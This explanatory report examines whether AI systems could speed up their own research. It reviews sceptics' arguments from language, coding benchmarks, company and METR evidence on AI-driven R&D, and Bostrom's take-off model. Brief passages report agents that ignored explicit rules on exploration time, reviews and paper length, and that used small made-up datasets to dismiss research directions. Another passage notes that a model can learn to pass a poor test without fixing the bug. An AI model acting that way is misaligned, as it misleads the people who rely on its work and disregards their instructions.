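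The Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 26% said that AI systems could already speed up their own research and development in a self-improving loop, another 21% expected this within two years, and a further 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. This is a much looser standard than doing an AI researcher's whole job better and more cheaply, because a system only has to contribute to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help.

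## Which arguments against self-improving AI depended on language being out of reach?

Some sceptics dismissed an intelligence explosion from self-improving AI as a fantasy. They argued that a machine must understand language to have human-level intelligence, and that nobody can build a machine that does, or that nobody knows how. The fullest versions of this argument are in two books, Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). Both first appeared before ChatGPT, so much of what they claimed has since been tested against later systems.

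Each argument combines a prediction that machines will fail at some task with a thesis about why. A machine that succeeds at the task refutes the prediction, but it refutes the thesis only if the thesis actually implied the prediction.

### Larson and the wet street

Erik Larson, a computer scientist who works on language processing, builds on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies rules to known facts, induction generalises from examples, and abduction guesses what would explain an observation. TechTalks interviewed Larson for *Abductive inference*, an article on his book. The article illustrates abduction with someone who steps outside and finds the street wet. It is sunny and the pavement is dry, so it has probably not rained. She sees a road-washing tanker further down the street and concludes that it wet the road.

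Larson thinks that people do this all the time when they use language, because a listener has to guess what a speaker means out of countless possibilities. He quotes Bar-Hillel on the infinity of facts that people know. His argument supplies a reason for the weakest step in the case for the completeness claim, the step from needing the right fact at the right moment to needing general intelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

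1. Understanding ordinary language requires abduction.
2. AI systems perform only deduction and induction, and machine learning is induction.
3. Abduction does not reduce to deduction, to induction or to any mixture of the two.
4. So no current method will produce a machine that understands language, however much data and computing power it gets.
5. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to understand language.
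6. So current methods do not lead to human-level AI, and talk of the superintelligence that is supposed to follow it is myth.

Larson does not say that human-level AI is impossible. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of his book in The New Atlantis, reports that he calls it a "scientific unknown" that would need fundamental breakthroughs. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, summarizes his argument as saying that human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and computers therefore do not have human-level intelligence. That conclusion is about the present and gives no reason to think that the breakthrough is far away.

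Larson gave more specific examples of failure. According to a reviewer for the Australian magazine Inside Story, one was that Google Translate still turned the *pen* in "the box is in the pen" into *stylo*, the French for a writing pen. Larson also wrote that machine learning was perpetually stuck on narrow applications, that models were "saturating", meaning that more data no longer improved them, and that they could not handle sarcasm. In *The limits of logic*, The Critic's reviewer concluded from Larson's book that everyday conversation was a "likely insurmountable" problem for machines.

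These predictions have mostly failed. The claim about narrowness has held up worst, since general-purpose models led the 2025 translation contest and earned a gold-medal score in the 2026 linguistics olympiad. The pen example was already weak in 2021, because RoBERTa had scored 90% on the Winograd schemas two years earlier, and some of those depend on the sizes of objects. Larson was partly right about saturation. GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 largely because it was bigger and was trained on more text, but he had written that new approaches would be required, and much of the later improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning.

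Larson's thesis is harder to test. A program can rank explanations with the formula that speech recognisers applied to words, which multiplies how likely the evidence would be under an explanation by how common that explanation is. If rain is twenty times as common as street washing, but a wet street beside a dry pavement is a thousand times as likely after washing as after rain, then washing is the more probable explanation by fifty to one. Larson told TechTalks that such probabilistic models "are variants of induction". He has a point, because the formula only ranks explanations that somebody has already listed, while the detective in an Edgar Allan Poe story he discusses has to think of an orangutan, which nobody else has considered. But a language model asked why a street might be wet will propose several explanations itself, and can then weigh them.

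Step 3 does not rule this out. Larson argued that the three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so two of them cannot be combined to produce the third. That may be true of arguments on paper, but induction describes how developers set a network's parameters. This does not settle what the network can do afterward, just as the fact that natural selection does not reason did not prevent it from producing brains that do.

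Researchers still disagree about whether models perform abduction or only imitate it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that the output looks like abduction but comes from a stochastic process that draws each token from a probability distribution. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, introduce a test of whether models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour, an ability they call poorly understood. The linguistics olympiad offers some evidence on both sides. Its problems require something very close to abduction as Larson describes it. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than most of the students, but the strong models tended to explain one question at a time.

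Larson has not changed his mind. In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (Larson, 2026), he grants that the systems can seem "uncannily capable" and puts the problem of grounding first, arguing that nothing ties a model's word *cup* to the cup on the kitchen table. He expects performance to get worse when someone asks about a slightly unusual physical scene, such as an oddly balanced object or a container with a strange opening. This prediction is fair and testable, but much narrower than the claim that machines would not be able to converse.

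### Landgrebe and Smith and the conversation no equation describes

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, go further than Larson and claim impossibility. They set out the argument from language in a paper three years before the book, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019):

1. No mathematical model can describe how people behave in conversation.
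2. A computer can only run mathematical models, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
3. A machine with general intelligence would have to be able to reproduce it.
4. Therefore no machine can have general intelligence.

They give three reasons for the first premise. First, conversations lack the Markov property, because what comes next doesn't depend only on the present state. A speaker can suddenly go back to something said an hour ago. Second, conversation varies as much as human culture does, so no collection of examples could be large enough. Third, much of what people mean never appears in their words, so no recording contains it.

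All three difficulties are real, but they apply to particular methods. A transformer can use earlier remarks as well as the last one. A learner that can generalise does not need an example of every conversation, just as Pereira's model did not need to have seen "green ideas". A learner can also recover some unspoken meaning from other texts, where people have spelled out what a speaker elsewhere left unsaid.

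The 2019 paper is useful because Landgrebe and Smith committed themselves on what would happen.

| What they expected in 2019 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Most people will "rapidly sense" that they are talking to a machine | In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games when it played a persona, and in 36% when it did not |
| Reinforcement learning cannot produce convincing conversation, because nothing in a conversation can be scored automatically | Developers train a second network to predict which replies people prefer, and use its predictions as the score |
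| It is "magical thinking" to expect language ability to emerge from more storage and computing power | GPT-3, built much like GPT-2 but far larger, went from 70.7% to 88.3% on the Winograd schemas without practice on similar questions |

The evidence supported them when they wrote. They described chatbots that fell back on replies like "I don't know" and became less coherent as they went on, and they noted that GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The first row of the table is still open to argument, because those games were short and casual and the stricter test came out so differently. They also said that machines could not master dialogue "in its full generality", which no experiment has tested. But their readers would not have expected a machine to fool most judges for even five minutes.

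According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book rests on the mind being a complex system, with language as its most important expression. The anonymous reviewer reports that Landgrebe and Smith consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The claim that it is sufficient makes their position easier to refute, because they would have to accept that a machine that mastered language was generally intelligent. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) presented the book as an answer to Elon Musk, who had said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The university said this would not happen, "not by 2025, not ever!", and its forecast for 2025 was better than Musk's.

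Since 2023 Landgrebe and Smith have defended the thesis but said less about conversation. In *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), they accept that a language model's output "can be very convincing" when a question resembles its training text, but say that performance declines on unfamiliar input. The collapse of the translation systems on Maasai fits this claim, but the olympiad results fit it badly. They also say that translation needs no semantics, and that machines will never understand anything because understanding depends on intentions, which machines lack.

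Their latest statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), now bases the argument mainly on ergodicity and treats conversation as one case among many. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. They borrow an illustration from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal chances, in every round. On average each round multiplies the money by 1.05, but a win and a loss together turn €100 into €90. If everyone starts with €100, then after a hundred rounds the average over a very large number of gamblers is about €13,000, while a typical gambler has about 50 cents left. Someone who knew only the average across gamblers would badly misjudge what would happen to any one of them.

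Applied to machine learning, the argument is that low error on past examples is a guide to future error only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Human life keeps producing new situations, so this condition fails, and a good score provides "no guarantee as to future performance".

That is right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean failure. People also learn from a limited past, and they usually cope with situations that nobody has met before. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this and call the ability intelligence. They reply that the brain manages it without being a mathematical model that anyone could write down. But an optimisation procedure found the model inside GPT-4.5, and nobody had to write it down. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such models exist but call them partial, in the way that a weather forecast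 is only a partial model of the weather.

These arguments also assume that a machine must do more than it needs to. A program might well need a model of a person's brain to predict exactly what that person will say next, but it only has to say something sensible to take part in the conversation. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten makes the related point that the brain does much besides think, and nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would have to copy. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of a small roundworm and still cannot model its behaviour. This is good evidence that brains are hard to simulate, but little evidence about whether engineers can build something different that does some of the same work.

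The 2026 essay also attacks the evidence from test scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, after an audit found flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on a harder replacement when it came out in 2025. But while memorised answers make a score too high, tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests do not prove their thesis, which is about all machines for all time.

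### Wilks on Watson

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a lecture on Bostrom's book by the language-processing researcher Yorick Wilks, fits this pattern only in part. Bostrom suggests that a system like IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could become at least weakly superintelligent if someone extended it to hold the whole Library of Congress. Wilks answers that Watson did not understand the texts it searched and won largely because it could press the button faster than a human. Most human knowledge is in ordinary text, and a machine that cannot understand text does not gain that knowledge by storing books.

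This is an argument about language, and Wilks called understanding text "the key intellectual problem". But he was talking only about Watson, and he did not call the problem insoluble. He left open whether a solution would represent knowledge in symbols or in some statistical form. Language models now use a statistical form and can answer questions on most subjects from what they learned in training, so Watson's limitations are no longer a good reason to dismiss Bostrom's suggestion.

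Most of his other objections have nothing to do with language, so fluent chatbots do not refute them. He doubted that making machines faster would make them better, and pointed out that progress in AI had come from better theories and algorithms and from larger capacity. He also saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to keep fixed goals, be the only one of its kind or turn against people.

### What the thesis can still show

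Landgrebe and Smith accuse their opponents of changing the meaning of words. They say that calling a language model's abilities "understanding" is like defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down. The same charge can be made against them. If understanding requires intentions, or a link between words and things that only a body can provide, then fluent machines cannot refute the thesis that machines don't understand language, but the thesis no longer predicts what those machines will fail to do.

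Philosophers can reasonably want such a definition, but it is of little use for deciding whether AI could improve itself. Suppose a model has no intentions and does not know what its words refer to. A researcher asks it for a program that trains a network with less memory, and the program works. It saves the same amount of memory whether or not the model understood the request. Landgrebe and Smith already say that translation needs no semantics. To rule out self-improvement, they would have to show that AI research needs semantics, and they have not tried.

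They concede in a footnote to the 2026 essay that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if someone carefully reviews their output. As long as people have to check the work, their time limits how fast the self-improvement loop can run. Whether machines can also take over the checking is an empirical question that does not depend on how understanding is defined.

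The grounding objection is weaker against AI systems that do AI research than against robots. A robot has to deal with physical objects such as cups and tables, but much AI research takes place inside a computer, where a system can run the code it has written and see whether the error went down.

One prediction that still stands bears on self-improvement. Larson, Landgrebe and Smith all expect systems that learn from past data to do badly in situations unlike that data. Research is supposed to produce new results, so if they are right, AI systems will be good at the routine parts of research but poor at finding new directions, and progress will still depend on people to find them. This claim is testable and a matter of degree, so it would make a runaway loop less likely but not impossible.

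### Objections that fluency leaves alone

Many arguments against an intelligence explosion never mentioned language, so a fluent machine does not count against them.

- Improvements may get harder to find, so that progress stays steady or slows down.
- Training needs chips, electricity and money. A system that thinks of a better design still has to wait for the hardware.
- Ideas need experiments. If it takes two months to train a large model and find out whether a change worked, a researcher who reads and writes a thousand times faster still waits two months.
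- François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that intelligence is always part of a wider system and cannot grow without limit like a "brain in jar". MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, denies that leading proponents hold the view he attacks.
- The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task. He doubts that a single machine built by a single project would race ahead of all the others.

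## How does skill with language lead to automated coding and AI research?

Language models learned to code through the same kind of training that taught them prose. Even Landgrebe and Smith concede that the models are effective at software engineering when someone checks the output. Coding is the step from fluent text to self-improving AI, because AI systems are programs.

### Programs are more predictable than prose

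Someone who hears "In Berlin today, Chancellor Angela" through radio static can supply "Merkel". Similarly, a programmer who sees `for(i=0;i<10` can supply `;i++){`, because loops that start that way nearly always continue the same way. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) used this comparison to argue that the programs people actually write are simple and repetitive, even though programming languages allow endless variety.

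To test the idea, they built word-counting models of ten Java projects, with the programmers' comments removed, and of two collections of English prose. Each model learned from 90% of a collection, and the researchers then measured its uncertainty about each next token in the other 10% in bits, where *n* bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely tokens. For English, the uncertainty fell from about 10 bits when the model ignored context to just under 8 bits, or roughly 250 choices, when it used context. For some of the Java code, it fell below 2 bits, or fewer than four choices.

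Some of the regularity in Java code comes from programmers' habits, such as the names they choose and the ways they write loops, and not only from Java's small, strict grammar. Hindle and colleagues tested this by training a model on one project and testing it on the other nine. Each project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's, which would not happen if the grammar they share explained everything. The experiment does not show how much of the regularity comes from habits. The gap between Java and English also depends on which English text is compared, since programmers' discussions on the website Stack Overflow are about as repetitive as code.

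Next-token prediction works on code at least as well as on prose. Public code also contains a lot of English, because programmers write comments describing what each piece is supposed to do. A model that learns to predict whole files has to learn which code tends to follow which description, and this allows a written instruction to work as a specification.

### What Codex showed

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They wrote the 164 short problems in their test set, HumanEval, by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published problems. For each one, the model receives the first line of a function and a description in English, such as "return the sum of all of the odd elements that are in even positions", and writes the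 rest. An answer counts only if it passes all the tests for that problem, of which there are 7.7 on average.

| Model | Parameters | Main training text | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | General text | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Mixed text, about 8% of it code | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | General text, then Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | General text, then Python | 28.8% |
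| Codex-S | 12 billion | The same, then correct standalone functions | 37.7% |

The smallest Codex model in the table had a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters but slightly outperformed it, so training on code mattered far more than size. Codex still had trouble with descriptions that chained many operations together and with tracking which operation applied to which variable. Yampolskiy had classed programming as AI-hard except in restricted domains. Short Python functions are arguably one such domain, but their descriptions were in ordinary English.

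Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether skill with language helps a model learn to code. They expected Codex to do better if it started from GPT-3, which already had a strong grasp of English, than if it started from scratch. The models that started from GPT learned faster but ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

Fluency in general prose therefore gave coding models a head start in 2021 but was not required. The experiment does not show that a coding model can do without language. The model trained from scratch still learned from files full of English comments and descriptive names, and HumanEval's descriptions are only a few sentences long. A model that must follow a forty-page design document, or work out what an irritated customer means, might gain much more from training on general prose.

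Later comparisons are hard to interpret. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) compares models trained only on GitHub code, such as CodeParrot, with models trained on a mixture of prose and code, such as GPT-J. But those models also differ in size, so differences in their scores could have several causes. A cleaner experiment would train two models of the same size for the same number of steps, one on code alone and one on prose and code, and compare them on tasks with long written specifications.

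### From a bug report to a tested fix

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing programs that already exist. Suppose a user of a sales program writes: "The weekly average is too low if we were closed one day." An AI agent that can open files and run commands might deal with the complaint like this:

1. It searches the project for "weekly average" and finds a function that adds up the sales and divides by seven.
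2. It connects the complaint with the code. A closed day has no entry, so the total covers six days but the program still divides by seven.
3. It writes a test for a week with six entries of 10. The average should be 10, but the program returns about 8.57, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
4. It changes the function to divide by the number of entries, and the new test passes.
5. It runs the project's older tests. One of them, for a week with no entries at all, now stops with the message "division by zero".
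6. It reads the message, looks up the project's documentation, and learns that an empty week should show a dash. It adds that rule, and every test passes.
7. It writes a short description of the change for a person to approve.

The agent relies on language at almost every step. The user never mentions code, division or missing entries, so the agent has to infer what went wrong, much as a reader infers which kind of pen could hold a box. The error message and the documentation are also text. But the agent can check whether its inference was right by running a test, which requires no understanding.

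Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a harder case from the company's own work. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

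Tests also help train the next model. Developers can let a model attempt the same bug many times, run the tests on every attempt, and adjust the network to make attempts like those that passed more likely. Judging an essay or a translation takes a human rater, or a second network that imitates one, but a computer can test a million bug fixes overnight. However, a model can learn to pass a poor test without fixing the bug, so the quality of the tests limits what it learns.

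SWE-bench tests this kind of work by giving a model a real open-source project and a real bug report. The model must fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. OpenAI dropped the checked version, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 after the audit that Landgrebe and Smith cite, so the final scores are a poor guide to how good the best models were. But the rise is too large for faulty tests or memorised solutions to explain, and scores rose similarly on CORE-Bench, where a model must rerun the code and data behind a published study and obtain the same results. Success on CORE-Bench went from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

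### What the AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic reports in an essay that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The essay includes several other measures, most of them with caveats from Anthropic.

| Measure | Result | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Counts lines, so it "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity |
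| Output that 130 research staff thought they gained from AI | About 4 times, for the median respondent | People tend to overestimate this |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another Claude model decides what counts as success |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 52 times faster in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025 | Depends on how much waste the starting code contains |

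A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the last row four times faster. This is the table's most informative comparison, because the model and the person had the same task and the result was a measured speedup.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

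IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press account, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so AI systems produced both the evidence and the rating. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure also measures the share of work rather than the share of progress. A company could automate a quarter of its tasks and gain little if people still did the slowest quarter.

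In "Research acceleration", a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

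*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The existing outside evidence shows why company employees' impressions need checking.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that AI tools made open-source programmers' tasks take 19% longer in early 2025. When it repeated the trial later that year, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for returning programmers, with an uncertainty range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by an estimated 4% for new recruits. METR thinks the true gain may be much higher, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment. It also found that programmers' own estimates of their speed could be quite unreliable.

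METR has since spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, summarises the findings, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is hard to reconcile with progress that roughly doubled in speed. People remained in control of the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

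METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, though outsiders cannot check most of it. The investigators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. He defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster.

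Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. An estimate of 1.9, with a range that includes 2, is compatible with both her reading and Anthropic's.

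### Research without an answer key

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without one. They took the central question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and web access, and was told to write a paper worthy of a top conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

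Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Many of the mistakes had little to do with programming or with reading the question:

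- The agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had chosen, then dismissed them on the strength of small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand.
- They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.
- Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course fundamentally afterwards, although they finished with time to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.
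- They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

The last failure counts as a failure of language in the broad sense, because a competent assistant who understands an instruction still follows it days later. The others look more like poor judgement of what evidence can support.

Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who know that a machine wrote the paper and have already answered the question in their own way may be harsh, but the scores were low enough that mild bias would not change the verdict. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the cause was probably not one company's model or how it was set up.

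Anthropic has reported a result that seems to contradict this one. In April 2026 its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% has closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

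Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project that Claude ran from end to end. Kirgis and colleagues class the same experiment as automatically verifiable, because a program could score every attempt. Both descriptions are fair, since the agents devised their own hypotheses and experiments, but humans chose the problem and built the scoring. With a score to improve, these agents far outperformed people, while those in the two NeurIPS studies did badly at research where they had to decide for themselves whether they had found anything.

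### Is it the tests rather than the language?

One objection, suggested by this contrast, is that automated research may have little to do with language and may instead be possible because programs can be checked. There is good evidence for this. Training on general text alone left GPT-3 unable to solve any HumanEval problem, and starting from a language model did not improve Codex's final scores. Checking also helps a great deal by itself. Chen and colleagues had Codex-S write 100 answers to each problem. Using the tests to choose an answer solved 77.5% of the problems, compared with 44.5% for the best method they tried that ran no tests.

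But tests can only identify a correct answer if something proposes one. On one HumanEval problem, a single attempt by Codex had a 0.005 chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Random strings of tokens would have no realistic chance, because even with a vocabulary of a thousand tokens, there are 10⁹⁰ possible 30-token answers. Training on text, including code, narrows the possibilities enough that testing can find a working answer. Google's AlphaEvolve uses this principle. Language models propose changes to programs, and an automatic score determines which ones are kept.

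Someone also has to say what the program is for. The test in the sales example existed only because the agent had worked out from a vague complaint what the user wanted. Deep Blue had perfect feedback on whether it had won at chess, but it couldn't understand a request to fix a bug. The objection therefore explains why coding has advanced faster than open-ended research, but it doesn't show that language is unnecessary.

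### Is research judgement a separate skill?

The other main objection is that reading papers and writing code are easy compared with deciding what to study, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, but offers two replies.

Models' judgement about research is improving. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and showed various models the work up to that point. Another Claude model then judged whether the AI or the person had suggested the better next step. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because the staff had picked moments when the human choice was poor. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models'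 suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more meaningful than either percentage, though it still depends on one AI model's judgement of another.

Anthropic's other reply is that progress rarely needs brilliant ideas. Most of it comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. Even if people kept all the direction-setting, they could steer far more work than before. There is a ceiling on this, known as Amdahl's law. If people must do a fraction *h* of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

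1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the whole job goes about 14 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the job can't go more than 20 times faster. If checking the AI's results raises the human share to 25%, that limit drops to four times. Anthropic has already found that human review of code is slowing its engineers down.

The shadow studies weaken Anthropic's second reply more than its first. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because they made ordinary decisions badly, such as whether a small handmade dataset could settle a question, not because they lacked a brilliant idea. Those decisions come up throughout the incremental work that Anthropic describes. In Anthropic's favour, a model developer can usually use benchmarks to check whether a change helped, so much of its work is easier to verify than academic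 research.

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for many years, still thinks language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (quoted in the French magazine Alliancy, "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence", September 2026). One of his arguments, which he has made in talks since 2023, is that errors accumulate. If each step in a long answer has a chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of finishing *n* steps without such an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500.

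Tests change this calculation, because a mistake that the model notices and repairs is no longer fatal. If tests caught nine in ten of those mistakes, the risk per step would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through five hundred steps would be about 61%. This may be why agents can now program for hours without going wrong. LeCun's argument fits the failed papers better, because those agents went wrong early, no test revealed the mistake, and they kept going.

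Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, AI could still take over much of AI research, since that requires only the skills that the research uses. Kirgis and colleagues can keep testing whether the missing judgement is one of those skills, because each new unpublished paper whose authors agree to act as reviewers gives them another question. They plan to repeat the exercise on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

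## What did early fluency do to the forecast of a sudden take-off?

Like the sceptics, some people who expected an intelligence explosion assumed that machines would master language late. One of their reasons for thinking the explosion would be sudden depended on this assumption.

### A fast reader in an unread library

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks how long AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it. He calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate one more likely than a slow one. He reasons with a simple equation:

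rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort buys a small gain. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so optimization power grows with its intelligence. If the two are proportional, the path depends on recalcitrance:

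| Recalcitrance | Intelligence |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Grows by the same amount every year |
| Stays constant | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Falls as intelligence rises (halving each time it doubles) | Heads for infinity within a finite time |

No machine could follow the last row to the end, since it would run out of chips and electricity first.

Bostrom therefore looked for reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. One was the content overhang, his term for the stock of written knowledge that an AI could absorb quickly once it could read well. He imagined a distant descendant of TextRunner, a program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. The descendant reads just as fast but understands as much as a ten-year-old. Building it, he said, was probably an AI-complete problem. It thinks faster than an adult and remembers more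 but knows much less, so it solves problems about as well as a person does. Within weeks it reads and masters the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent, without any improvement to its design.

In a toy model of the jump, problem-solving ability is skill multiplied by knowledge, and an adult scores 1 on each. Bostrom's reader scores 10 on skill and 0.1 on knowledge, so its ability is 1. If the library raises its knowledge to 10, its ability becomes 100.

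### Language models read the library first

The scenario requires a system that can read well before it has read much. Language models developed in the opposite order, because they learn to read by predicting large amounts of text.

The Library of Congress has roughly 25 million catalogued books, or 2.5 trillion words at a generous 100,000 words each. Llama-3-70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Most of that text was not from the library's books, but it was several times as long, and the resulting model was not superintelligent. In the toy model, Llama has a high knowledge score of 10 and a skill of perhaps 0.05, which gives it an ability of 0.5. Its skill has to double to reach human level, and reading the library again would not help much with that.

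Bostrom had written that the overhang would make improvement easy if an AI reached human level without access to the written material, or without being able to digest it. He did not claim that this had to happen, so language models removed one route to a sudden take-off without refuting his equation.

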